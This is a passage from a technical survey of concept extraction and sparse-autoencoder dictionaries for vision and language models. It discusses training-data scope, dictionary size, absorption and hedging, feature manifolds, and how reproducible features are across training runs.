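Fel and colleagues point out that extracting concepts from a class works like CRAFT's recursive step, which splits a concept into parts, except that the starting concept is the class itself, given by its label. A class dictionary therefore describes how one known category breaks down, not which concepts the network has overall.

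The narrow scope also has drawbacks within the class. The factorization needs enough images, which a rare class may not have, and it can't separate things that always occur together. Suppose every dog photograph in the toy example contained fur and grass in the ratio of three to two. The single vector (6, 5, 4, 4) would then rebuild all of them exactly, and the method would have no basis for separating fur from grass. Adding a photograph of an empty lawn, with the activation (0, 3, 6, 6), would require a second vector, and the method could then tell the two apart.

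### Pooling the class dictionaries

Heads, jeans and vegetation appear in photographs of many other classes. Each class is factorized separately, so the next factorization will probably extract some of these concepts again. Pooling 25 concepts from each of 1,000 classes gives a ResNet50 dictionary of 25,000 vectors, about 12 for every neuron in the last layer. The first 82 classes are enough to make the dictionary overcomplete.

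Many of the 25,000 vectors may be duplicates, but the pool would still be overcomplete with more than about two distinct concepts per class. Pooling enough classes makes any method's dictionary overcomplete, whatever the network represents, so this isn't evidence of superposition.

Merging the duplicates requires a rule for when two vectors stand for the same concept. Suppose the dog photographs yield "grass" as (0, 1, 2, 2), while the sheep photographs yield (1, 1, 2, 2) because the grass in them usually appears with a little wool. The cosine similarity of these vectors, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1, is about 0.95, but they could still be either one concept or two.

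*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares sparse autoencoders trained on astronomy papers with others trained on machine-learning papers. Only a small subset of features had a close counterpart in the other field. Even some pairs with a similarity above 0.95 had little meaning in common, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations".

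Mistakes are especially hard to explain without a common dictionary, because a mistake involves two classes. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that a classifier mistook an orange for a lemon because of the peel texture the fruits share. The lemon dictionary has a vector for the peel, but it doesn't show whether the network represents orange peel with the same vector, or why the evidence for "orange" was weaker.

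An analyst loses more by working one class at a time when the classes overlap more. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) describes classifiers that learn a set of concepts for all classes during training. On ImageNet, tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat shared a concept, but on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, each concept belonged to a single class.

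### Why language models led to a single dictionary

A language model has no short list of classes to work through, because its output can be any token in its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Gemma 2B's has about 256,000. Extracting 25 concepts for each of Gemma's tokens would produce 6.4 million vectors.

Most tokens would also make poor classes. Parekh and colleagues could extract concepts for "dog" because the photographs it describes are similar. The contexts that lead to "the" have hardly anything in common, and a concept such as legal language would recur for thousands of tokens.

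*Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, explains why a single dictionary can work in place of one per class. A dataset may span a great many concepts, but one sentence or image usually contains only a few. A sparsity rule can therefore keep each description short, as working on one class at a time did, while the dictionary covers the whole dataset.

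As with the older methods, the short description doesn't show what matters to a given output. But researchers using those methods only had to score about 25 candidates from the relevant class, while researchers using a general dictionary have to find the relevant features first.

### The training data affects which concepts appear

Training an autoencoder minimises average error, so a concept's frequency matters as much as its size. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature for a rare concept would lower the squared error by 5 whenever the concept occurs, but it occurs in only 1 of 10,000 activations, so the average gain is 0.0005. Splitting a common concept into two finer ones might lower the error by just 0.01 each time, but in 1 of 10 activations, for an average gain of 0.001. Training therefore favours the split, if we ignore the sparsity penalty. On a specialised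 corpus where the rare concept occurs in 1 of 100 activations, the average gain from its feature is 0.05, so training would strongly favour that feature instead.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows one way common concepts could use up a dictionary's features. In a toy experiment with points on a circle, extra features kept lowering the loss slightly by dividing the circle into shorter arcs. If this also happens in real models, common concepts could take features that rarer ones need.

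Even very large dictionaries miss some concepts the model knows. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report on a small Qwen chat model, isolates the effect of the training text. The researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer with the same settings, using web text for one and chatbot conversations for the other.

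| Training text | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81% | 74% |
| Web text | 75% | 81% |

The difference was much greater for refusal. The researchers computed a direction associated with refusing by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones. One feature from the conversation dictionary matched this direction better than a combination of 32 features from the web dictionary. The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the web dictionary to learn a separate feature for them.

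They then repeated the training on the base model, the version before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. For this concept, the text mattered more than the model version. The evidence comes from one small model, with one training run per dictionary.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid choosing a corpus by training autoencoders on text that the model had generated from an empty prompt. They trained each autoencoder twice from different random starts and counted the features with a close match in the other run. For the language model Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched with the model's own text and 13% with FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike anything this model normally produces. On five other models, ordinary web text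 usually did slightly better than text the models had generated. An unsuitable corpus can evidently make features less consistent between runs, but the model's own text isn't clearly the best alternative.

Methods that rely on labelled concepts also depend on their data. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used two collections of annotated photographs to label the same neurons. One neuron got the label "bathtub" with the first collection and "cat" with the second, and another got "pool table" and then "airplane". This dependence is obvious in class-based extraction, because the analyst chooses the class. A general dictionary also reflects its corpus, but this is easier to miss because the dictionary can look like an inventory of the model.

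### Dictionaries for one domain

O'Neill and colleagues propose going partway back to the narrow scope. They trained autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, or about 50 million tokens. These autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same size. Their features included specific medical concepts such as "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis".

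They conclude from these results that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. Explained variance can't establish this, because it is an average and missing a rare concept barely changes it. The experiment with web text and conversations also suggests that a specialised dictionary will do worse outside its domain.

CRAFT selects a class of images by the model's decision, while O'Neill and colleagues select a domain of texts by subject. Their dictionary has more features for medicine, but someone who wants to know why the model suggested a particular diagnosis still has to find out which of those features affected that answer.

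The small corpus may not be a serious obstacle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can reconstruct activations well after training on far less data than researchers typically use, although getting the same features in each run takes more data.

### Whole-dataset dictionaries for images

Image models can also need a single dictionary for the whole dataset, so the need does not come only from the switch to language. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Neither model sorts images into a fixed set of classes, so CRAFT would have no classes to select images by unless someone added a classifier.

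For each model, a single dictionary of 24,576 features was trained on all of ImageNet. It is almost the same size as the dictionary pooled across classes for a ResNet50, but its features were learned together, so a concept that occurs in many classes doesn't need a separate vector for each.

One CLIP feature responded to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. No ImageNet class stands for a country, so an analyst searching class by class would have had no obvious place to look for the concept of Brazil.

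Stevens and colleagues found nothing comparable in DINOv2, where the best candidate for a "Brazil" feature responded most strongly to lamps. Since both dictionaries came from the same images, the training data can't be the only influence on the features. But the researchers searched by hand for single features, and DINOv2 might represent Brazil with a combination of several.

They also tested a DINOv2 feature for sand on labelling each region of a photograph, a task that had played no part in the extraction. In a convincing but hand-picked example, they suppressed the feature throughout the image, and the labels for the sandy regions changed to "earth, ground" and "water" while the rest hardly changed.

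In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined DINOv2 more systematically, using 32,000 concepts to describe activations of 768 numbers each. Each activation uses at most eight concepts, and the reconstructions explain over 88% of the variance. But the model has 261 activations per image, most of them for patches, so a full description of one photograph could involve up to 2,088 different concepts, which is too many to read even though the code for each patch is very sparse.

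To find out which concepts matter for a task, they took simple linear models that perform it from DINOv2's activations. They multiplied each concept's average amount by the weight that the linear model gives to its vector. Three tasks drew on different parts of the dictionary, often with little overlap:

- Classification used the widest range of concepts.
- For segmentation, which divides an image into labelled regions, all of the 50 most important concepts followed the outlines of objects.
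- For estimating depth, the important concepts included perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture.

A dictionary extracted for classification alone could easily have left out much of this. The wider scope also makes it easier to interpret an odd kind of concept that ranked among the top three for rabbits, foxes and cats. It was active nearly everywhere in the image except on the animal, and it disappeared when the animal was removed. Someone who saw only rabbit photographs would probably call it "background", but could see that the label was wrong by looking at photographs of similar places without rabbits.

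### What the wider scope gained and lost

A shared dictionary can still produce a short list for one class. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) presents a dictionary of 16,000 concepts for DINOv2 and identifies the five most important for "rabbit", including separate concepts for the ears, face, body and paws. The same dictionary has concepts for the undersides of things as different as birds, zebras and airplanes, which could not be found from any single class. For models with a suitable classifier on top, a shared dictionary is clearly better than separate class dictionaries, though it requires an extra calculation.

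Reading the whole dictionary is harder. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) worked with 131,072 features from a model that answers questions about images. They examined only the first 5,000, under 4%, partly to match an earlier study. Even with another AI model proposing the descriptions, they obtained concepts for only 2,893 of these.

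The older concepts may also be readable partly because of the models they came from, rather than their narrow scope. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how well 377 people could predict where sparse autoencoder features would be active in new images and describe what those features represented. Features from two models trained on labelled classes were consistently easier to interpret than features from four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv2. ACE, ICE and CRAFT were developed on classifiers, the kind of model whose features were easier to interpret in this test.

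A general dictionary doesn't yet work equally well for every later research question. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently from one kind of question to another. Extracting concepts from one class is still simpler when a researcher wants to explain a single decision by an image classifier and has plenty of photographs. A general dictionary is worth training when the research question involves several classes or the model has no classes, provided the training data contains enough examples of what the researcher wants to find.

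## How many concepts to extract

After choosing the training data, we must also choose how many concept vectors the dictionary should hold. This number is the cluster count in k-means, the rank in a factorization and the dictionary size in a sparse autoencoder. In each case, it equals the number of columns in the code table U.

The older methods set the same small number of concepts for every class. Ghorbani and colleagues chose 25 clusters for ACE by trial, and Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments with CRAFT. ACE's 25 is an upper limit, because the method deletes clusters that are too rare. It keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the 50 photographs. If they come from a quarter to a half, the cluster needs more than 50 segments, and if they come from fewer, it needs more than 100. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested tuning such settings for each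 class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city.

### ICE's sweep from 5 to 50 concepts

Zhang and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of concepts. They used k-means, PCA and NMF to build dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts, in steps of 5, for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and for 200 species in a collection of bird photographs. This took about 1,000 hours of computing.

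As the number of concepts grew, the predictions from the rebuilt activations came closer to the original ones. PCA did best and k-means worst. NMF was close to PCA in small dictionaries but fell behind in larger ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to how the two methods use additional vectors. In the toy example of fur and grass, the best single vector for the three photographs is about (1, 0.84, 0.77, 0.60), a blend of fur and grass. Given a second vector, PCA keeps the blend and adds a vector at right angles to it, which must contain negative numbers. NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, so it replaces the blend with separate vectors for fur and grass. Changing the number of concepts in NMF can therefore change all of them, and a concept from a dictionary of 10 may have no counterpart in a dictionary of 20.

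Zhang and colleagues point out that software could choose the number of concepts automatically if the analyst specified how accurate the explanation has to be, which is easier to justify than a specific number. But they also wanted people to understand the concepts. Their experiment with human participants used dictionaries of 10 concepts and showed only the five with the highest weights, whereas keeping the accuracy loss to 2 to 5% required at least 30 concepts. The study doesn't show whether people would understand the concepts in the more accurate dictionaries equally well.

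### Splitting only the concepts that need it

CRAFT's recursive step can find finer concepts without enlarging the whole dictionary. It factorizes a concept's strongest crops again at an earlier layer. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues recruited 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning.

In one test, the volunteers saw five crops and picked the one that belonged to a different concept from the same class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which it fitted better.

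| Result | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop out, original concepts | 70% | 61% |
| Found the odd crop out, sub-concepts | 75% | 67% |
| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76% | 75% |

The improvement in finding the odd crop was barely statistically significant for lay people and not significant for experts. Both lay people and experts clearly preferred sub-concepts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sub-concept is a narrower set of crops, which will tend to resemble each other more closely. People might prefer a still narrower set for the same reason, so an analyst can't use the test to decide when to stop splitting.

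### Why the error curve gives no stopping point

Sparse autoencoders require a second number, the L0, which is the average number of features active in a code. In k-means the L0 is always 1, and in NMF it is whatever the factorization produces.

Templeton and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder's training loss fell roughly as a power law of the compute used, as long as they divided the compute well between more features and more training steps. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Researchers can use this scaling law to choose both numbers for a given amount of compute, but they need another way to decide how much compute to use.

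The reason is the shape of the curve. In the toy example, the squared error is about 70 with one vector and no more than 2 with two, so the curve has a sharp corner at the right number. A power law has no corner. For autoencoders trained on astronomy abstracts with 16 active features, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an error of about

0.61 × m^(−0.12),

where m is the number of features. Each doubling of the dictionary removes 8% of the remaining error, whether it starts from a thousand features or a million. Halving the error takes a dictionary about 320 times as large.

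Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for GPT-4 that includes the number of active features, k:

error ≈ 0.61 × k^0.26 × m^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085).

An error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation. The formula gives these values:

| Active features | 131,072 features | About 1 million | About 17 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
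| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

At the smallest size, quadrupling the number of active features lowers the error more than making the dictionary eight times as large. The last column comes from the second term of the formula, which doesn't depend on dictionary size. Gao and colleagues didn't expect such a limit and suggest that the activations may contain noise or some other kind of structure. The limit doesn't provide a stopping point either, because the error approaches it gradually.

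They also warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, since a larger dictionary offers more vectors to choose from and so makes a low error easier to achieve. An infinitely large dictionary could have a vector for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature but reveal nothing about the model, like k-means with a separate cluster for every photograph. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, similarly says that the training loss is imperfectly connected to how useful the features are, and that this connection may break down at large enough scale.

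A concept's frequency is a more informative guide, because Templeton and colleagues found that it is linked to the concept's chance of having a feature. They took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counted how often the names occurred in text, and checked which ones had their own features. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion working features to have an even chance.

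With this rule, a researcher can work out the size from the rarest concept of interest, but still has to choose that concept. If a concept has no feature of its own, a combination of other features may still represent it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### How the size changes the concepts

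Enlarging a dictionary adds rarer concepts and also changes the existing ones, so the choice of size affects more than coverage.

The best-known effect of enlarging a dictionary is splitting, in which one feature becomes several more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. ACE's separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea seem to be a small-scale example of splitting. Splitting does little harm if the analyst can tell that the pieces belong together, but it means that the number of features isn't the number of concepts in the model.

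A dictionary that is too small causes a different problem, called hedging. Suppose that (1, 0) represents tennis, that a visible racket adds (0, 1), and that one in five tennis pictures shows a racket. Four pictures then have the activation (1, 0) and the fifth has (1, 1). If the dictionary has room for only one vector, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the vector with the lowest average squared error is about (1, 0.24). Its error is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the pure tennis vector. The feature looks like a tennis feature, but its vector includes part of the racket direction because the two occur together, so steering with it would also add some of the racket direction to every activation it is applied to.

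A dictionary with two vectors could represent tennis and rackets separately. A picture of tennis with a racket would then need a coefficient of 1 on each vector, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the second vector is instead the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, which stands for "tennis with a racket", the same picture needs only that vector, and the penalty is 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a tennis feature that switches off whenever a racket is visible. An encoder can easily learn this, because with the weights (1, −1) the tennis feature is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1).

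This is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. The reconstruction is perfect, and every picture that activates the tennis feature does show tennis, so an analyst who looks only at those pictures would see nothing wrong. But someone who used the feature to find tennis pictures would miss one in five. Such gaps would be serious in a feature meant to detect dangerous requests.

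*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also describes a softer form, in which the general feature stays on but fires more weakly as the specific feature fires more strongly. A check that only records whether features are on or off would not detect this.

### No canonical set of features

Early work on sparse autoencoders raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made this idea testable. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature is made up of simpler ones).

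"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether smaller dictionaries are complete by adding features from larger ones and measuring the change in reconstruction error. It uses eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a feature lowers the error, the smaller dictionary was missing information that the feature captures. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the added feature counts it twice. Such a feature can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of being added alongside them.

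Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the features by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, features from the larger dictionary tended to lower the error when their similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. They added these features and swapped the rest in for the similar old ones, moving from 768 features to 12,288. On average, the error fell with both kinds of step. The larger dictionaries contained new information as well as new versions of old features, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

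Some of the new versions resembled several old features, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to illustrate what may be happening. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary even though it contains no new information. With 20 colours and 50 shapes, the same process would turn 70 features into 1,000.

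To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the concept vectors of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and many of the parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries.

This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't consist of indivisible units, but weaker evidence that the smaller parts are more basic. A model may well represent Einstein as a single concept whose vector overlaps with those for other scientists and other Germans. Someone also had to choose the second autoencoder's dictionary size, and a different size could produce different parts. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

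### The wrong number of active features

The coloured shapes also show why the L0 matters. If every picture has one colour and one shape, the right number of active features is two. If only one feature can be active, the dictionary needs a feature for each combination of colour and shape to reconstruct the pictures properly. If three are active, training can use the extra one for small corrections that don't correspond to a colour or a shape.

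Reconstruction error can't determine how many features should be active, because it keeps falling as more become active. Other measures give conflicting results. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of active features (L0), simple patterns of tokens became worse at describing when features fire. But individual features became better at 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text, and removing a feature affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens. These trends did not hold when the number of active features came close to the number of dimensions. With 512 active features in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the classification results got worse again.

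An L1 penalty also makes the number of active features hard to control. In Anthropic's experiments on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising the penalty's strength from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from 82 to 9 and increased the error from 0.10 to 0.25. In another case, halving the total number of features while doubling the training time changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered the average number of active features by 30%. Because losses at different penalty strengths aren't comparable, Anthropic chose the strength that gave the most useful features. This choice relied on the analyst's judgment, as did ACE's choice of 25 clusters.

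### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are designed to learn features at several levels of detail. In one version, the features have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own. It requires the same of successively larger groups that include them, up to the full dictionary. The early features have to cover as much as possible, so they should stay general, while the later ones can add detail.

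In the tennis example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the tennis feature and the full one contains both features. For a picture with a racket, (1, 1), an inner dictionary with the ordinary tennis feature has a squared error of 1. If absorption switches off the tennis feature, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the error is 2. Absorption still reduces the L1 sum by 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the L1 penalty is strong.

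The same arithmetic suggests that nesting can bring back hedging while it discourages absorption, because the inner dictionary is small and the best vector for a dictionary of one was (1, 0.24). The researcher also has to choose the size of every inner dictionary.

Grandien and colleagues tested whether methods of this kind produce sensible hierarchies in autoencoders trained on visual data. They first set out what a hierarchy of general and specific features should look like:

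- Each feature should be understandable, and a specific feature should be narrower than the general one above it.
- The specific features under the same general one should be related to each other.
- Whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, usually at least as strongly, and the two should rise and fall together.
- When "tennis" is active, at least one of its more specific features should often be active as well.

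They measured each requirement without a reference hierarchy. For instance, they calculated the share of images activating the specific feature that also activated the general one. In the tennis example with absorption, this share would be zero. They found that the features generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both forms of absorption systematically damaged them. Nesting may reduce absorption, but the pressure towards sparse codes that causes it remains.

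### Concepts that don't fit one feature

Asking for the right number of features assumes that each concept needs exactly one feature. The days of the week, which some language models represent as a circle, are one counterexample.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, ages, temperatures and colours also lie on curves or curved surfaces (manifolds). Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects its output.

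A sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of features can combine in different amounts to describe every point. For a circle in a plane, three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart are enough. Alternatively, each feature can cover one stretch of the curve, which might take seven features for the days of the week or seventy for finer divisions.

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these happens on artificial data with known shapes, using 512 features and varying how many were active. Small groups of features captured the shapes best when about four were active. The shapes broke up across unrelated features when fewer were active, while having more active meant that many redundant features fired for each point, none of them specific. Autoencoders for real models gave a fragmented mixture of the two solutions.

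To reassemble the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that tend to fire together or to exclude one another. On the artificial data, this recovered the original shapes without labels. They consider this method unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things, but the best currently available. If they are right, researchers should count groups of features instead of single features, and the size of the dictionary matters less as long as the groups can be found.

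Image models can also spread one concept over several features for a reason unrelated to curves. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that ordinary training treats every patch of an image separately, so shuffling the patches would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't favor one feature that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered bits of it. The same is true of ICE, because reordering the rows of the activation table doesn't affect the factorization.

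Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each code into a part that neighbouring patches should share and a part for local details such as edges. It recovered the known concepts better than ordinary autoencoders in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On DINOv2, its features matched recognisable regions more closely, but its reconstructions were less accurate, mainly in fine detail. This is another reason not to choose a dictionary by its reconstruction error alone.

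### Where the choice moved

Even at larger scale, researchers still have to choose how many concepts to extract. They used to keep the number small because a person had to read the whole list. Now the limit is mostly the available compute, and more compute has made it possible to give rare concepts their own features, which a dictionary of 25 could not do.

In exchange, researchers have to set the L0 as well as the dictionary size, and with nested dictionaries the inner sizes too. A poor choice is also harder to notice. Someone reading 25 concepts for "police van" can see that two are duplicates or that one is a blend, but nobody can check millions of features for gaps left by absorption.

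The most defensible approach is to estimate how rare the task's relevant concepts are, train or download dictionaries of several sizes, and test the chosen features on examples they should detect, including very specific ones. Claims about what a model represents should also state the dictionary's size and L0, because the number of features for a concept can vary between dictionaries. For example, one of Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco, while another has eleven.

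## Do repeated runs find the same concepts

If the same method produces different concepts each time it is run, a claim about what a network represents may depend on which run the analyst looked at. The concepts also become less useful in practice because, as Squires and Ravikumar point out, the same change to them alters the activation differently depending on which run supplied them.

### Why there can be more than one answer

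Two runs can disagree because their searches stop at different local minima, as can happen with the alternating algorithm for NMF. They can also disagree because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, in which case a better search doesn't help them agree.

Gillis's example showed that NMF can have more than one perfect dictionary, but more data can sometimes rule out all but one. If two photographs have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), a dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds both pairs exactly, and so does a dictionary made of the pairs themselves. Adding photographs with the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) would rule out the second dictionary, because only (1, 0) and (0, 1), or multiples of them, can rebuild all four pairs without negative numbers. NMF is therefore more likely to have a single solution when some inputs show each concept alone.

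An overcomplete dictionary has more freedom. For example, a dictionary might have three vectors in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. Every activation in the plane lies between two neighbouring vectors, so it needs at most two non-zero amounts. Rotating all three vectors by 60 degrees gives a different dictionary for which this is also true. If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, both dictionaries have the same error and the same average L1 penalty, so even unlimited data would not favour one over the other.

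### Measuring agreement

The order of the vectors in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair up the vectors from two runs. They usually compute the cosine similarity of every possible pair and use the Hungarian algorithm, an efficient matching procedure, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For dictionaries D and D′ with k vectors each, the agreement is the average over the matched pairs:

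agreement(D, D′) = (1/k) × [cos(d₁, d′₁) + … + cos(dₖ, d′ₖ)],

where d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ. If one run finds "fur" as (2, 1, 0, 0) and "grass" as (0, 1, 2, 2), while another finds (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 2, 2), the similarities are 1 and 0.95, and the agreement is about 0.97.

Very different results can have the same average agreement. The two rotated dictionaries have an agreement of 0.5, because each vector is 60 degrees from its partner, yet they describe the same plane. The agreement is also 0.5 if half the vectors recur exactly and perpendicular vectors replace the rest. Many researchers therefore also count the vectors whose partner has a similarity of at least 0.7.

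Duplicates can also inflate the average. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicates from dictionaries for the image model CLIP, and agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.78. They also compared codes by checking whether the amounts of two matched concepts rise and fall together over the same inputs.

### Changing only the random seed

In small class-level tests, k-means and NMF found fairly similar concepts in different samples of images. Early reports on sparse autoencoders were also encouraging. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the random seed, based on two seeds.

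Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a very different result. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the language model Pythia 160M. The two used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and its concept vector both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

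Training more autoencoders kept producing new features. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run was almost unrelated. A single run therefore misses interpretable concepts that another run would have found.

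Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than those with TopK, which may explain why earlier studies found over 90% of features shared in GPT-2. Those studies also used smaller dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

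Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that do not reappear in other runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. This is higher reproducibility than Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and features were matched only by their concept vectors.

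The unstable features mattered less. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing stable features still did much more damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

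Individually, the unstable vectors rarely returned, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. We would expect this if each run had learned different directions within the same plane. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known concepts, 20 of which shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in each run, while features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

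With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Switching from TopK to an L1 penalty nearly eliminated them, but at a similar number of active features the reconstructions explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. A third option is to pool the features from several runs, remove duplicates and keep those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, dictionaries built this way reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, but the method requires training several autoencoders first.

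### Keeping the concept vectors close to the data

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can place its concept vectors anywhere, including in directions where no activation lies. *Archetypal SAE* adds the constraint of archetypal analysis, which keeps every concept vector inside the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of real activations. In symbols,

D = WA,

where A is the activation table, each row of D is a concept vector, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1.

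With hundreds of millions of activations, W would be far too large to train, so the researchers used k-means to reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres and trained only the weights on those centres. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each vector, which lets it lie slightly outside the hull. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay the same.

They compared methods on the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts and four runs that differed only in the random seed.

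| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The relaxed version, built on TopK, raised the agreement from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance fell by only 0.2 percentage points. It also requires an initial clustering step and leaves a small share of features dead. Some of the gain may come from the clustering itself, because runs that share one set of centres have common anchor points before training begins.

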